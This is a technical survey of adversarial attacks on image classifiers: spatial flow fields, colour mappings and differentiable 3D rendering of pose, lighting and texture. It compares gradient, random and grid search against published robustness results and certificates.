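Flow fields can represent any rotation, but flow attacks tend not to find them. Sun and colleagues reported in 2021 that stAdv mostly rearranges pixels within small regions and leaves the overall shape alone, whatever the penalty weight. They suggest that local rearrangement is enough to fool the classifier, particularly where colours change sharply, and that nothing in the objective favours a change of shape. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, which show a tendency but not how often it holds. The flow fields that Xiao and colleagues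 plotted look similar, with the largest displacements near edges. The gradient explains this pattern, since the sampling slopes are zero where neighbouring pixels are equal.

A second result from Sun and colleagues supports the comparison with pixel noise. They attacked ordinary networks and networks trained on pixel noise, using either a flow field or a six-parameter affine transformation. Both attacks used sign steps on the cross-entropy loss. The table gives accuracy averaged over several attack strengths. Caltech-256 is a collection of photographs of everyday objects.

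| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Flow field | 14.4% | 38.2% |
| | Affine | 16.7% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flow field | 9.3% | 72.3% |
| | Affine | 57.3% | 18.9% |
| Caltech-256 | Flow field | 34.6% | 88.0% |
| | Affine | 49.7% | 21.7% |

Training on pixel noise helped against flow fields on all three datasets, as one would expect if small flow fields act like noise. On the ordinary networks, the flow attack was stronger than the pixel-noise attack, although the limits on the two aren't directly comparable. Both attacks used the same loss and type of step, so flow attacks don't need L-BFGS or the score-based loss to succeed.

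The affine results may not support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that robustness to pixel noise comes at the expense of robustness to rotation. On the CIFAR-10 networks of Engstrom and colleagues, gradient ascent also left the ordinary network far more accurate than the noise-trained one, but the grid search reduced both to 6% accuracy or less. At least on CIFAR-10, the apparent loss of robustness may only mean that gradient ascent works better on the noise-trained network.

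### Does the search find the worst flow field?

stAdv searches for a smooth flow field that produces the chosen label, and any such field counts as a success, so its success doesn't show that it finds the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues' rotation attack had to find an error within fixed limits, and they could compare it with a grid search. That comparison is infeasible for flow fields, because a grid with only two values for each of 2,048 displacements would have 2²⁰⁴⁸ points.

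Later versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit, which defines an allowed set. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, note that the best penalty weight may differ between datasets, so it is a poor measure of distortion. They instead limit the difference between neighbouring displacements, to 0.1 in their experiments. But small differences can add up to 3.1 pixels across a 32-pixel picture, and the limit doesn't restrict uniform shifts. Aydin and colleagues limit each displacement to less than one pixel horizontally and vertically, and move only the colours, not the brightness. Their attack still fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 88.8% of pictures, compared with 98.1% without the limit. Liu and colleagues also set a limit but adjust it during the search, so their success rate of almost 100% wasn't measured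 on one fixed allowed set.

Even with a fixed limit, a failed search doesn't prove that a picture is safe. In *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) instead compute the range of values that each pixel can take under the allowed flow fields, then follow those ranges through the network. If the network gives the correct label for every combination of pixel values in those ranges, no allowed flow field can make it misclassify the picture.

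On a small MNIST network trained on pixel noise, they certified 97 of 100 digits against all flow fields that move pixels by up to 0.3 pixels horizontally and vertically. At 0.5 pixels they certified 76, and 85 when neighbouring displacements could differ by at most 0.1. A faster but less precise method certified none of the digits at 0.5 pixels without the smoothness limit, so a digit without a certificate may still be safe. *DeformRS* (2021) obtains guarantees against any flow field of small enough total size by averaging a classifier's outputs over random displacements, but the guarantees apply only to the averaged classifier.

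An attack and a certificate for the same network and limits would bound the worst case from both sides. If an attack fooled 10% of the pictures and certificates covered another 80%, only the remaining 10% would be in doubt. The published results are hard to combine this way because ADef's fields moved some pixels by more than a pixel on average on ordinary MNIST networks, while the certificates cover much smaller moves on specially trained networks.

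A grid search over rotation angles offers another partial check on whether a flow attack finds the worst case. If the allowed displacements are large enough to include rotations of up to 30 degrees, the worst flow field must be at least as bad as the worst of those rotations. A flow attack that ends at a lower loss than the grid search has therefore missed the worst case. None of these flow-attack papers reports such a test. Xiao and colleagues and Alaifari and colleagues also don't report how often random flow fields of the same size cause errors, so their papers have no equivalent of worst-of-k.

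Sun and colleagues offer indirect evidence that adding a flow field makes the search itself easier. They combined a flow field with an affine transformation and plotted the loss on CIFAR-10, and the surface looked far smoother than the one Engstrom and colleagues had plotted for rotation and translation. But the plot by Sun and colleagues is a two-dimensional slice through more than 2,000 dimensions, and such a slice can miss most local maxima. When the flow field is zero, the loss over angles and shifts is the same as it was without the flow parameters. The extra parameters can let the search climb beyond a low peak, but a smooth plot doesn't show that the search will reach the worst case.

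### Newer models

Flow attacks also work on vision transformers. Liu and colleagues report that stAdv fooled two of them, ViT and Swin, on every picture, as it did three convolutional networks. Cutting a picture into patches, as both transformers do, evidently doesn't protect a model against small local shifts of its pixels.

Much of the work from 2025 uses flow attacks to test defences on small images. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) includes stAdv in a standard set of attacks. It uses a limit of 0.05 and attributes it to Xiao and colleagues, but their original attack has no limit and uses 0.05 as the weight of the penalty. Results labelled stAdv can therefore come from quite different optimisation problems.

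*NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradients for defence. Given the type of distortion but not its parameters, it searches for the clean picture and the flow field that together best explain the altered picture. It does the same for blur and for patches that cover part of the picture. Averaged over the three types of attack, it kept 70.8% accuracy on traffic signs, compared with 43.2% for a similar defence designed for pixel noise. The average doesn't show how much of the gain came from flow fields.

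For vision-language models, the closest evidence comes from the 2026 wrinkle attack by Hu and colleagues. It also gives every pixel its own displacement, but a small set of parameters, such as the strength and frequency of the wrinkles, controls them all. A genetic algorithm with up to 350 trials per picture lowered the accuracy of four CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, from 93–98% to 42–66%. A version labelled "random", presumably without the search, lowered accuracy to within 9 to 11 points of those results. With so few parameters, random choice causes most of the drop, as it did for rotations on CIFAR-10. The shading added to the wrinkles may also contribute. Hu and colleagues don't compare the attack with a gradient search over a full flow field, which would show how much more damage independent displacements can do to these models.

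## How do gradient attacks through colour mappings work?

A colour mapping changes each pixel's colour by a rule that gives all pixels of the same colour the same new colour. The pixels stay in place, so the attack needs no resampling and avoids the blur and kinks that bilinear sampling adds to a rotation. The best-known example is ReColorAdv, which Laidlaw and Feizi introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They reason that people notice a uniform change less because darkening every red in a picture, for example, preserves its shapes and shading.

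### A table of new colours

A colour is three numbers, such as its amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), so it is a point in a cube. ReColorAdv lays a regular grid over the cube and stores a new colour for each grid point. These stored colours are the transformation parameters. For a colour between grid points, ReColorAdv takes a weighted average of the new colours at the eight surrounding grid points, using trilinear interpolation, the three-dimensional version of bilinear sampling.

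No stored colour may differ from the original by more than a limit ε in any of its three coordinates, and the program enforces this by clipping. In RGB the limit is 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255 for pixel noise. Similar colours should also change in similar ways: if green gets lighter, so should yellow-green. Laidlaw and Feizi found this hard to impose as a strict limit, so they turned it into a penalty and minimise

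$$\max\Big(z_y(x') - \max_{j\neq y} z_j(x'),\; 0\Big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_m \sum_{n\in N(m)} \lVert d_m - d_n\rVert,$$

where z_j is the classifier's score for label j, y is the correct label, d_m is the colour change at grid point m, and N(m) is the set of its neighbours. The first term is the correct label's lead, which reaches zero once another label catches up. (Laidlaw and Feizi print the two scores the other way round, which would reward correct answers. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, give the loss with the sign shown here.) The second term is stAdv's smoothness penalty, applied to colours instead of positions, with the same weight of 0.05.

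The choice of colour space affects how natural the result looks. Equal distances in RGB don't look equal to people, and RGB doesn't separate brightness from hue. CIELUV has one coordinate for brightness and two for colour, and distances in it roughly match the differences people see. In Laidlaw and Feizi's example photograph, the RGB attack left bright green patches, while the CIELUV attack looked more realistic. Their CIELUV grid has only 16 levels of brightness, and 32 for each colour coordinate. With a finer brightness scale, the attack could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

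### Fixed weights

The mathematical difference from a rotation is easiest to see in a grey picture. Suppose a brightness curve has control points at 0, 0.5 and 1, with stored outputs θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂. A pixel of brightness 0.3 lies 60% of the way from the first point to the second, so its new value is

$$0.4\,\theta_0 + 0.6\,\theta_1.$$

The weights depend only on the pixel's original brightness, so they stay the same throughout the search. Rotation is the reverse, because its weights change with the angle while the brightness values being averaged stay the same.

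The gradient is correspondingly simple. If pixel i gives weight w_{im} to control point m, and cᵢ is the classifier's slope at that pixel, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_m} = \sum_i c_i\, w_{im}.$$

A second pixel, of brightness 0.8, has the new value 0.4θ₁ + 0.6θ₂. If the classifier's slopes are 2 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, the slopes for the control points are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for θ₀, 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 for θ₁, and −1 × 0.6 = −0.6 for θ₂. The pixels' contributions partly cancel at θ₁, the only control point they share. The attacker should raise θ₀ and θ₁ and lower θ₂.

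Because the picture is linear in the stored values, averaging two tables averages the two pictures they produce. Averaging two rotation angles does not average the pictures. A picture rotated by 10 degrees is not the average of the same picture rotated by 0 and by 20 degrees.

The colour mapping therefore can't add peaks of its own to the loss. Suppose a classifier with two labels computes its score as a weighted sum of pixel values. Under a colour mapping, the score is also a weighted sum of the stored values, and the loss rises whenever the correct label's score falls. If each stored value is limited only to a fixed range, gradient ascent has no peak to stop at below the highest one. Under a rotation, the same classifier can have many peaks, because its score rises and falls as the rotation moves the picture's details across the weights.

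A neural network can still make the loss jagged. In RGB, the pictures that ReColorAdv can produce form a flat slice through the set that pixel noise can produce with a limit of 0.1. Mądry and colleagues started pixel-noise attacks from many points and found loss peaks of similar height. This is encouraging, but they used a smaller limit on CIFAR-10, and a slice can have low peaks that the full set doesn't. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with a colour table.

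On small pictures, the table also gives the attacker a lot of freedom. The CIELUV grid has 16,384 points and so 49,152 parameters, 16 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has pixel values. Each of the picture's 1,024 pixels uses at most eight grid points, so at least half the points have no effect on the picture. Apart from the smoothness penalty, pixels with clearly different colours can change almost independently. ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10 is therefore closer to pixel noise than you would expect from a single global function.

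The attack works nearly as well with far fewer parameters than the tens of thousands in the full RGB table. Laidlaw and Feizi also tried a separate curve for each RGB channel, which takes 75 parameters if each curve kept the grid's 25 levels. These curves reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 9.3%, compared with 8.2% for the full table.

### Where the kinks return

The linearity argument is exact only if the table contains the values that the classifier receives. With CIELUV, the program has to convert the new colours back to RGB, and this conversion is nonlinear.

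Clipping pixel values puts kinks in a colour mapping, where its slope changes abruptly. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) searches over one number each for hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. Its brightness attack adds the same amount to every pixel and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. A pixel of brightness 0.9 gets brighter until the added amount reaches 0.1. After that it stays at 1, so its slope with respect to the added amount is zero. If most of the picture is already white, the gradient carries little information.

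Hue is worse for gradient ascent. It is a position on a colour wheel that runs from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. As a fully saturated colour goes round the wheel, its green component rises from 0 to 1 over the first sixth of a turn, stays there for a third, falls back over the next sixth, and stays at 0 for the last third. Red and blue follow the same pattern from different starting points, so the slopes change abruptly six times per turn. A hue shift isn't linear either. Halfway round the wheel from red to cyan is a yellowish green, while the average of red and cyan in RGB is grey. And since a full turn restores the original picture, any rise in the loss must be followed by a fall.

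Programs also handle the ends of the hue scale differently. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, wrap hue around, so a red pixel can shift in either direction. Hsiung and colleagues' formula clips hue, so a red at the start of the scale can't shift backward, and the slope in that direction is zero.

Laidlaw and Feizi had a related problem when they tried ReColorAdv in HSV, a colour space whose coordinates are hue, saturation and value (a measure of brightness). They call the derivative of the conversion from RGB "highly discontinuous", so they replaced the conversion with an approximation. The attack then reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 2.1%, compared with 4.4% in CIELUV. It was therefore stronger in HSV, though they had reason to prefer CIELUV for how the images look.

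### ReColorAdv against trained networks

In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi tested ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32, alone and combined with stAdv and with pixel noise of up to 8/255. The combined attacks apply the changes in sequence and optimise all their parameters together. Each search ran for 300 steps and kept the point with the lowest loss. The table gives accuracy in percent. TRADES is a training method that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness to pixel noise.

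| Training | Untouched | ReColorAdv | Pixel noise | stAdv | ReColorAdv + noise | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Pixel noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| ReColorAdv + noise | 88.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All three | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |

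Training on pixel noise protected the network against ReColorAdv slightly better than training on ReColorAdv itself did. This is consistent with a colour table on a small picture acting much like noise. An ordinary network that converted every picture to greyscale kept only 4.1% accuracy under the attack, because ReColorAdv can still change the brightness.

The table also contains evidence that the search misses the worst case. On the network trained with ReColorAdv and noise, stAdv alone reduced accuracy to 2.7%, but all three attacks together reduced it only to 4.6%. The combined attack could have kept the colours unchanged and added no noise, so its worst case must be at least as bad as stAdv's. Provided the limits were the same, the combined search missed errors on at least 1.9% of the pictures.

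The number of steps also affects how strong the attack is. Increasing it from 100 to 300 lowered the accuracy of the network trained on all three attacks from 15.4% to 5.5% against ReColorAdv with noise. It lowered TRADES's accuracy from 64.8% to 59.2% against ReColorAdv alone. Laidlaw and Feizi don't report longer runs, so accuracy might fall further with more steps.

### Simpler colour attacks

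Hosseini and Poovendran searched at random instead of using gradients. They shifted the hue and saturation of the whole picture by separate random amounts, trying up to 1,000 pairs until the label changed. The range of saturation shifts started near zero and widened with each trial, which favoured pictures with natural-looking colours. This two-parameter attack cut the accuracy of a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. More than 14% of the pictures fooled the network on the first trial.

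Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) introduced ACE in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*. It adjusts a brightness curve for each RGB channel, much as photo-editing software does. Each curve has K straight pieces, normally 64, and the parameters θ₁ to θ_K are the heights by which the pieces rise. With four pieces, a pixel value of 0.6 falls in the third piece and becomes θ₁ + θ₂ + 0.4θ₃. If all four heights are 0.25, it stays at 0.6. The output is again linear in the parameters, though raising θ₁ also affects every brighter pixel. A penalty keeps the heights close to equal. Their later version, AdvCF, divides the heights by their sum, so the output is no longer linear. Along any straight line in the parameters, however, each pixel value still only rises or only falls.

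cAdv, by Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, discards the colours and has a pretrained neural network colour the picture again. The network takes hints, small patches of colour at chosen places, and the attacker uses gradients to change both the hints and their positions. This isn't a colour mapping, since two pixels of the same original colour can end up different. Nor is the output linear in the hints. The attack nevertheless produced a chosen wrong label on 99.7% to 100% of pictures for three ImageNet networks, so linearity isn't necessary for finding an error.

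Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, ran these attacks on the same ResNet-18 and 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures:

| Attack | Search | Pictures misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.1% |
| Random hue and saturation | Random | 93.4% |
| ReColorAdv | Gradient | 98.6% |
| ACE | Gradient | 99.4% |
| cAdv | Gradient | 100.0% |

Random search over two numbers comes within 7 points of the best gradient attack. The two results aren't directly comparable, because hue shifts have no limit and can turn grass purple, while ReColorAdv must stay close to the original colours.

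### Gradient ascent against random and grid search

For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues optimised ACE's colour curve with both gradients and random search. The gradient attack fooled the network more often and in far fewer iterations, and the gap grew with the number of pieces in the curve. They found the same with AdvCF, even when random search had ten times as many trials.

They attribute this to the exponential growth of the parameter space, but the way they draw random curves probably contributes. They draw each height independently from a uniform range, so with many pieces the high and low ones average out, and the curve stays close to the straight line that leaves colours unchanged. If the program rescales the heights to add up to 1, a random curve with 64 pieces typically moves the middle of the brightness range by only about 0.04, a quarter as much as one with 4 pieces. Gradient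 ascent can raise neighbouring pieces together and produce much stronger curves. A random search over smoother, more strongly bent curves would be a harder baseline to beat.

No published work seems to compare gradient ascent with a grid search on a colour family small enough to enumerate. Hsiung and colleagues use gradient steps for transformations with one parameter, where a grid would be easy to run. Zhao and colleagues quote a result for ColorFool, a "grid search-based" colour attack, but ColorFool uses random trials and a different transformation.

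Recent work enumerates colours or runs colour attacks without making this comparison. *The Shape of Events* (2026) measures the accuracy of nine networks at ten hue rotations, 36 degrees apart. The network trained on adversarial pixel noise lost the most accuracy. Similarly, Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation shifts cut the accuracy of a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 8.4%. Noise training gave protection against ReColorAdv, but a hue shift can move a colour channel from 0 to 1, far beyond the noise limits used in training.

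The effect isn't universal, though. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) attacked a noise-trained ResNet-50 with hue and saturation shifts and succeeded on only 14.2% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 30.8% for cAdv. They had picked photographs that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, which probably made the attack harder. People rated the photographs altered by either attack as clearly less real than the originals.

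The missing comparison would take little computation. A grid of 36 hue shifts by 21 saturation shifts has 756 points, fewer than the 1,000 trials Hosseini and Poovendran allowed per picture. Running gradient ascent on the same pictures over hue and saturation, and separately over a brightness curve with three control points, would show whether it comes closer to the worst case when the output is linear in the parameters.

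## How far do gradients through a 3D renderer help?

Rotating a photograph only rearranges what the camera recorded. To show a classifier the same bus from behind or at dusk, an attacker needs a 3D model of the bus and a renderer. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) defines a renderer as a function that takes a camera, geometry, materials, lights and textures and outputs an image. A differentiable renderer also passes gradients from the image back to the scene. In the attack formula, T is now the renderer, and p can be a viewing angle, the brightness of the sky or the paint on the bus.

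Gradients through a 3D renderer work well for lighting and surface colour but have worked less well for pose, the object's position and orientation. In the most direct comparison, gradients from a differentiable renderer did worse than random search, although a more accurate gradient did better.

### From a scene to a picture

A common way to describe an object is as a mesh, a list of triangles whose corners are points in space. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, set the pose with six numbers: three rotation angles (yaw, pitch and roll) and a shift T along three axes. A corner v moves to

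$$v' = R_{\text{yaw}}\,R_{\text{pitch}}\,R_{\text{roll}}\,v + T,$$

where each R is a rotation matrix. The camera then projects the corner onto the picture. A point at distance Z in front of the camera and X to the right of its axis appears fX/Z pixels right of the centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. If a point is 100 pixels right of the centre at distance 4, it moves inward at 100/4 = 25 pixels per unit of distance as the object recedes.

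For each pixel, the renderer finds the nearest triangle that covers the pixel's centre. It looks up the colour at that spot in the texture, a flat picture wrapped around the object, and adjusts it for the light. As long as the same triangle stays in front, the colour changes smoothly with the pose, and the chain rule gives its slope much as it does for rotating a flat image.

### The jump at an edge

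When an object's edge crosses the centre of a pixel, the pixel jumps from the background colour to the object's colour. *Learning to Rasterize Differentiably* (2022) describes this as a step function. The ordinary gradient therefore fails for the same reason it fails when a program rotates a picture by copying pixels.

Suppose a plain disc of brightness 0.8, 100 pixels tall, lies on a background of 0.2. Moving it one pixel to the right changes about 200 pixels by 0.6, brightening about 100 on its right side and darkening about 100 on its left. But at almost every position along the way, the derivative of every pixel with respect to the disc's position is zero, so gradient ascent would never move the disc.

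With a textured object, the ordinary gradient is nonzero but incomplete, and it can have the wrong sign. If the texture inside the outline raises the loss by 0.3 per pixel of movement and the moving outline lowers it by 0.5, the loss falls by 0.2 per pixel. The ordinary gradient includes only the texture's effect, so the search moves the object the wrong way.

Flat rotations avoid this problem because bilinear sampling replaces the jump in value between neighboring pixels with a gradual change. They also never reveal hidden surfaces, as 3D rotations can. A front view of a bus has no pixels from its underside, so even a perfect gradient at that view is of little use for predicting how the classifier would respond to the bus lying on its roof.

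### Slopes for edges

One solution is to draw the picture with hard edges but use a different rule for the gradient. *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) replaces the jump with a linear ramp when computing the gradient. The result points in a plausible direction, but it isn't the gradient of the picture that the classifier receives. *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (Laine, Hellsten and colleagues, 2020) criticises this mismatch. It also criticises OpenDR, an older renderer that infers gradients from the finished picture, for treating highlights as if they were painted on the surface. OpenDR's gradient therefore wrongly implies that sliding a flat mirror sideways would move the reflections too.

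*Soft Rasterizer* (2019) changes the picture instead. It makes each triangle fade out around its edges, so a pixel's colour depends smoothly on the position of every corner. Gradients reach even hidden triangles, which could help a search turn an object towards a side that isn't yet visible. However, Laine and colleagues note that solid objects become transparent near their edges. More blur gives more useful gradients but a less accurate picture, so the user has to choose how much to apply.

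Laine and colleagues keep solid objects solid and blend colours only where an outline passes between two neighbouring pixels. Suppose pixel A, of brightness 0.9, belongs to the object, and pixel B, of brightness 0.1, to the background. Their centres are one pixel apart, and the outline crosses the line between them 0.7 of the way from A to B. The object therefore covers roughly the first 0.2 of pixel B, which gets 20% of A's colour:

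$$0.1 + 0.2 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.26.$$

If the outline moves further into B, the pixel brightens by 0.8 per pixel of movement. This slope matches the picture the program draws. The blend is exact only for long horizontal and vertical edges, and the program can miss an outline if the triangles along it are too small to cover any pixel centre.

In one test, Laine and colleagues used these gradients to recover the corners and colours of a cube from pictures of only 4 by 4 pixels, in which the average triangle covered about half a pixel. They left out the roughly one run in four that ended with the mesh folded through itself. The method failed at 2 by 2 pixels.

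Other renderers trace random light paths and can handle shadows and reflected light, but the randomness makes their pictures and gradients noisy. According to Laine and colleagues, one such renderer takes about 100 milliseconds per picture for a simple scene, even without indirect light. That is slow for an attack with hundreds of steps on thousands of pictures.

Gaussian splatting does without triangles. It builds a scene from many soft ellipsoids, or splats, fitted to photographs. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, give the strength of a splat at position x as

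$$g(x) = \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\big),$$

where μ is its centre and Σ sets its size, shape and direction. Its strength is 1 at the centre, 0.61 one standard deviation away and 0.14 two away, so it has no sharp edge. The program projects the splats onto the picture and blends them according to their opacity. The colour can still jump when two overlapping splats swap places in the front-to-back order, but an ordinary outline now has a slope.

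These methods all address discontinuities in the renderer's output, but they don't smooth the classifier's response as an object rotates. Gradient ascent can therefore still stop at a low local maximum, even when the gradients are accurate.

### Lighting, where nothing moves

An attacker who changes only the lighting avoids the edge problem, because the outlines don't move. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018; not the group behind SSTA) describes the light around an object as a sum of 49 smooth patterns, called spherical harmonics, for each of the three colours. The attacker sets the strength of each pattern in each colour, so there are 147 parameters.

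For a matte surface, the brightness of a pixel is

$$I = \rho \sum_k U_k\, w_k(n),$$

where ρ is the surface colour, U_k the strength of pattern k, and w_k(n) a weight that depends only on the direction n the surface faces. The picture is therefore linear in the lighting parameters, so, like a colour table, the lighting adds no peaks of its own to the loss unless pixel values clip. This simplicity depends on the renderer's assumptions. It treats all surfaces as matte and all light as coming from far away, and it leaves out shadows and light reflected from other objects.

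Most of the attacker's influence comes from about 27 of the 147 numbers. According to Liu and colleagues' formulas, 18 of the 49 patterns have no effect on a matte surface, and the nine smoothest reproduce its brightness to within about 1%. Even so, the search usually fooled a ResNet-101 in fewer than ten steps, or a few seconds, making it label a T-shirt a miniskirt, for example.

Liu and colleagues also tried a daylight model with only three parameters (the cloudiness of the sky and two angles for the sun). They still found adversarial lighting but report that this was harder, which they attribute to the small number of parameters. Either fewer daylight images fool the network or the search gets stuck more often. Testing a grid of values for the three parameters could have shown which.

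Gradient search fooled the classifier more often than random changes of the same maximum size, for both lighting and shape. The comparison doesn't show whether gradient search would beat the best of several random changes, which was the harder test for rotations.

In a separate experiment, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on 500 real photographs of oranges under projected light. Accuracy was 4.6% with ordinary training, 40.4% after adding 100 pictures rendered under random lighting, and 65.8% after adding 100 rendered under adversarial lighting. So training with lighting found using gradients helped more than training with random lighting, though the test covered only oranges in one laboratory.

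### Shape changes that act like paint

To change an object's shape, Liu and colleagues subdivide its mesh until it has more than 10,000 vertices, then move the vertices. Their gradient includes the change in shading as each triangle tilts, but leaves out any change in which surfaces are visible. They justify this omission by considering only infinitesimal movements.

Alcorn and colleagues object that such tiny changes of shape amount to changes of texture, and the geometry supports them. If one corner of a triangle rises by a tenth of the triangle's height, the triangle tilts by almost 6 degrees. In a fine mesh, the corner barely moves compared with the whole object, but the shading changes noticeably. The attack in effect adds light and dark patches to the surface while hardly changing the object's outline.

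The attack still works despite this objection, because the program redraws the altered mesh and the classifier gets the new picture wrong. But the objection limits what the result shows about gradients, since the search never computed the effect of a moving outline. Liu and colleagues list derivatives of visibility as future work that could make "adversarial poses" possible.

The adversarial shapes also rarely worked from new viewpoints. A shape that Liu and colleagues optimised for five views fooled the network in only 3.6% of other views, compared with 64.2% for lighting optimised the same way. Shading on triangles that face away from the camera can't affect the picture, whereas lighting affects it from every view.

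*MeshAdv* (2018) likewise uses gradients to change the shape or texture of a mesh under known camera and lighting settings, with a penalty to keep the object looking natural. Such attacks have thousands of parameters and can change different parts of the object almost independently, so they are more like flow fields or pixel noise than a rotation.

### Random search against gradients over pose

Alcorn and colleagues tested the effect of pose by rendering 3D models of 30 traffic-related objects, such as school buses, traffic lights and park benches, on a plain background. Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, recognised 83% of the pictures in ordinary views. Its median accuracy was 3.09% in random poses, which included upside-down and distant objects.

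An attacker who accepts any wrong label needs no gradients, because a single random pose usually works. One of the paper's main findings is that 99.9% of the poses that fool Inception-v3 also fool AlexNet, an older classifier, but this finding is weakened by AlexNet's 99.67% error rate on random poses.

Alcorn and colleagues made the search harder by requiring each run to aim for a particular wrong label. For each object, they targeted the 50 wrong labels that random poses had produced most often, and they ran each method 50 times per target, for a total of 75,000 runs per method.

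Every run began with the same kind of random search. The program tried ten random poses at each of 30 distances and started from the one with the highest probability for the target label. Three methods then had 100 steps each:

- Random search kept drawing new poses, within a range set by the two most promising distances.
- The finite-difference method estimated each slope by rendering the object at two slightly different poses and dividing the change in loss by the change in the parameter.
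- The third method used the gradients of Kato and colleagues' differentiable renderer.

The table gives medians over all pairs of object and target. The number of renders follows from the procedure.

| Method | Renders after the shared start | Runs that hit the target label | Highest target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 100 | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | about 1,800 | 92% | 0.41 |
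| Renderer gradients | 100, plus backward passes | 32% | 0.22 |

Finite differences clearly outperformed gradients through the renderer for the same number of steps. They can also account for pixels that switch colour as an edge moves, which an ordinary derivative leaves out. Suppose an outline is several hundred pixels long and lies 100 pixels from the axis of rotation. Alcorn and colleagues used a difference of 0.001 radians, which moves the outline by about 0.1 pixels. A few dozen pixels then switch colour between the two renders, and those switches contribute to the estimated slope.

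But the finite-difference method also used about 2,100 renders per run, including the 300 starting poses, compared with 400 for random search. It represented each angle by its sine and cosine, which made nine parameters in all, and each parameter needed two renders per step.

If every random pose were an independent attempt, a search that misses its target 22% of the time with 400 poses would miss it less than 0.1% of the time with 2,100. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since a run can settle on the wrong distances. The targets also favoured random search, because they were the labels it found most often. Still, the experiment doesn't show that finite differences would beat random search with equal computation.

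It also doesn't show how close any method came to the highest possible target probability. Alcorn and colleagues had already rendered a million random poses of each object under the same lighting, and the highest target probability among them would have been a useful reference.

### Why the 32% needs care

Alcorn and colleagues warn that the result for renderer gradients is not directly comparable with the other two, because the differentiable renderer produced different images. Its lighting settings had different effects, so the researchers matched the appearance by eye. Unlike the ordinary renderer, it also didn't subdivide meshes automatically, so they subdivided them beforehand, which raised the average from about 10,000 triangles to 148,000. Small differences remained. The target labels also came from the ordinary renderer, and some may have been harder to reach with the differentiable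 one.

They still believe the gradients, which they describe as surprisingly noisy, were part of the problem. They say finite differences also did better in preliminary tests that used only the differentiable renderer. They don't give the data for those tests, which would have been the fairer comparison.

One workaround was to replace the single rotation with a chain of 50 and adjust all of them at each step, which raised the success rate and shortened the search. The benefit may come partly from longer steps. If 50 rotations about the same axis each turn by a tenth of a degree, the object turns by 5 degrees, and a larger step size for one rotation might have had the same effect. Using six cameras instead of one made the results worse on both objects tested.

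The experiment is therefore better evidence about one early renderer than about renderer gradients in general. It does show that accurate gradients can help optimize pose when the search starts from a good point. This is compatible with the failure of gradient ascent on 2D rotations, where Engstrom and colleagues started each run from a single random point instead of the best of 300.

A modern differentiable renderer might offer the same advantage with much less computation, because one backward pass computes the gradients for all six pose parameters, whereas finite differences needed 18 renders. Repeating the comparison with the blended edges of Laine and colleagues would test this, provided all three methods used the same renderer.

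### Simulators and splats up to 2026

Most later work optimises an object's surface instead of its pose. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks that use differentiable rendering and counts 15 that change texture, 7 geometry, 5 pose, 2 lighting and 1 the camera or sensor.

Texture is easier to optimise with gradients than viewing angle. If the pose and lighting are fixed and the surface is matte, the image is linear in the texture colours. The outlines don't move, and the attacker can adjust thousands of colours independently. A successful texture attack is therefore weak evidence that gradients can find the worst viewing angle.

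Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, brought texture attacks into a realistic simulator. Their software, UNDREAM, draws each picture in Unreal Engine, a game engine with realistic lighting and weather but no gradients. It sends the loss gradient for the pixels to Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer that has a matching copy of the scene and computes how to change the texture. Unreal Engine then uses the new texture in the next round.

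In their tests, classification accuracy fell from 100% to 9.5%, and average precision, a standard score for object detectors, fell from 100% to 6.9%. The attacks could change the texture without limit. The user can set the camera, weather and lighting, but the search doesn't optimise them. As with Kato and colleagues' renderer, the gradient doesn't exactly match the picture the model receives. The texture attacks worked despite this mismatch, but it could matter more for pose, where small errors in the position of an outline affect the gradient.

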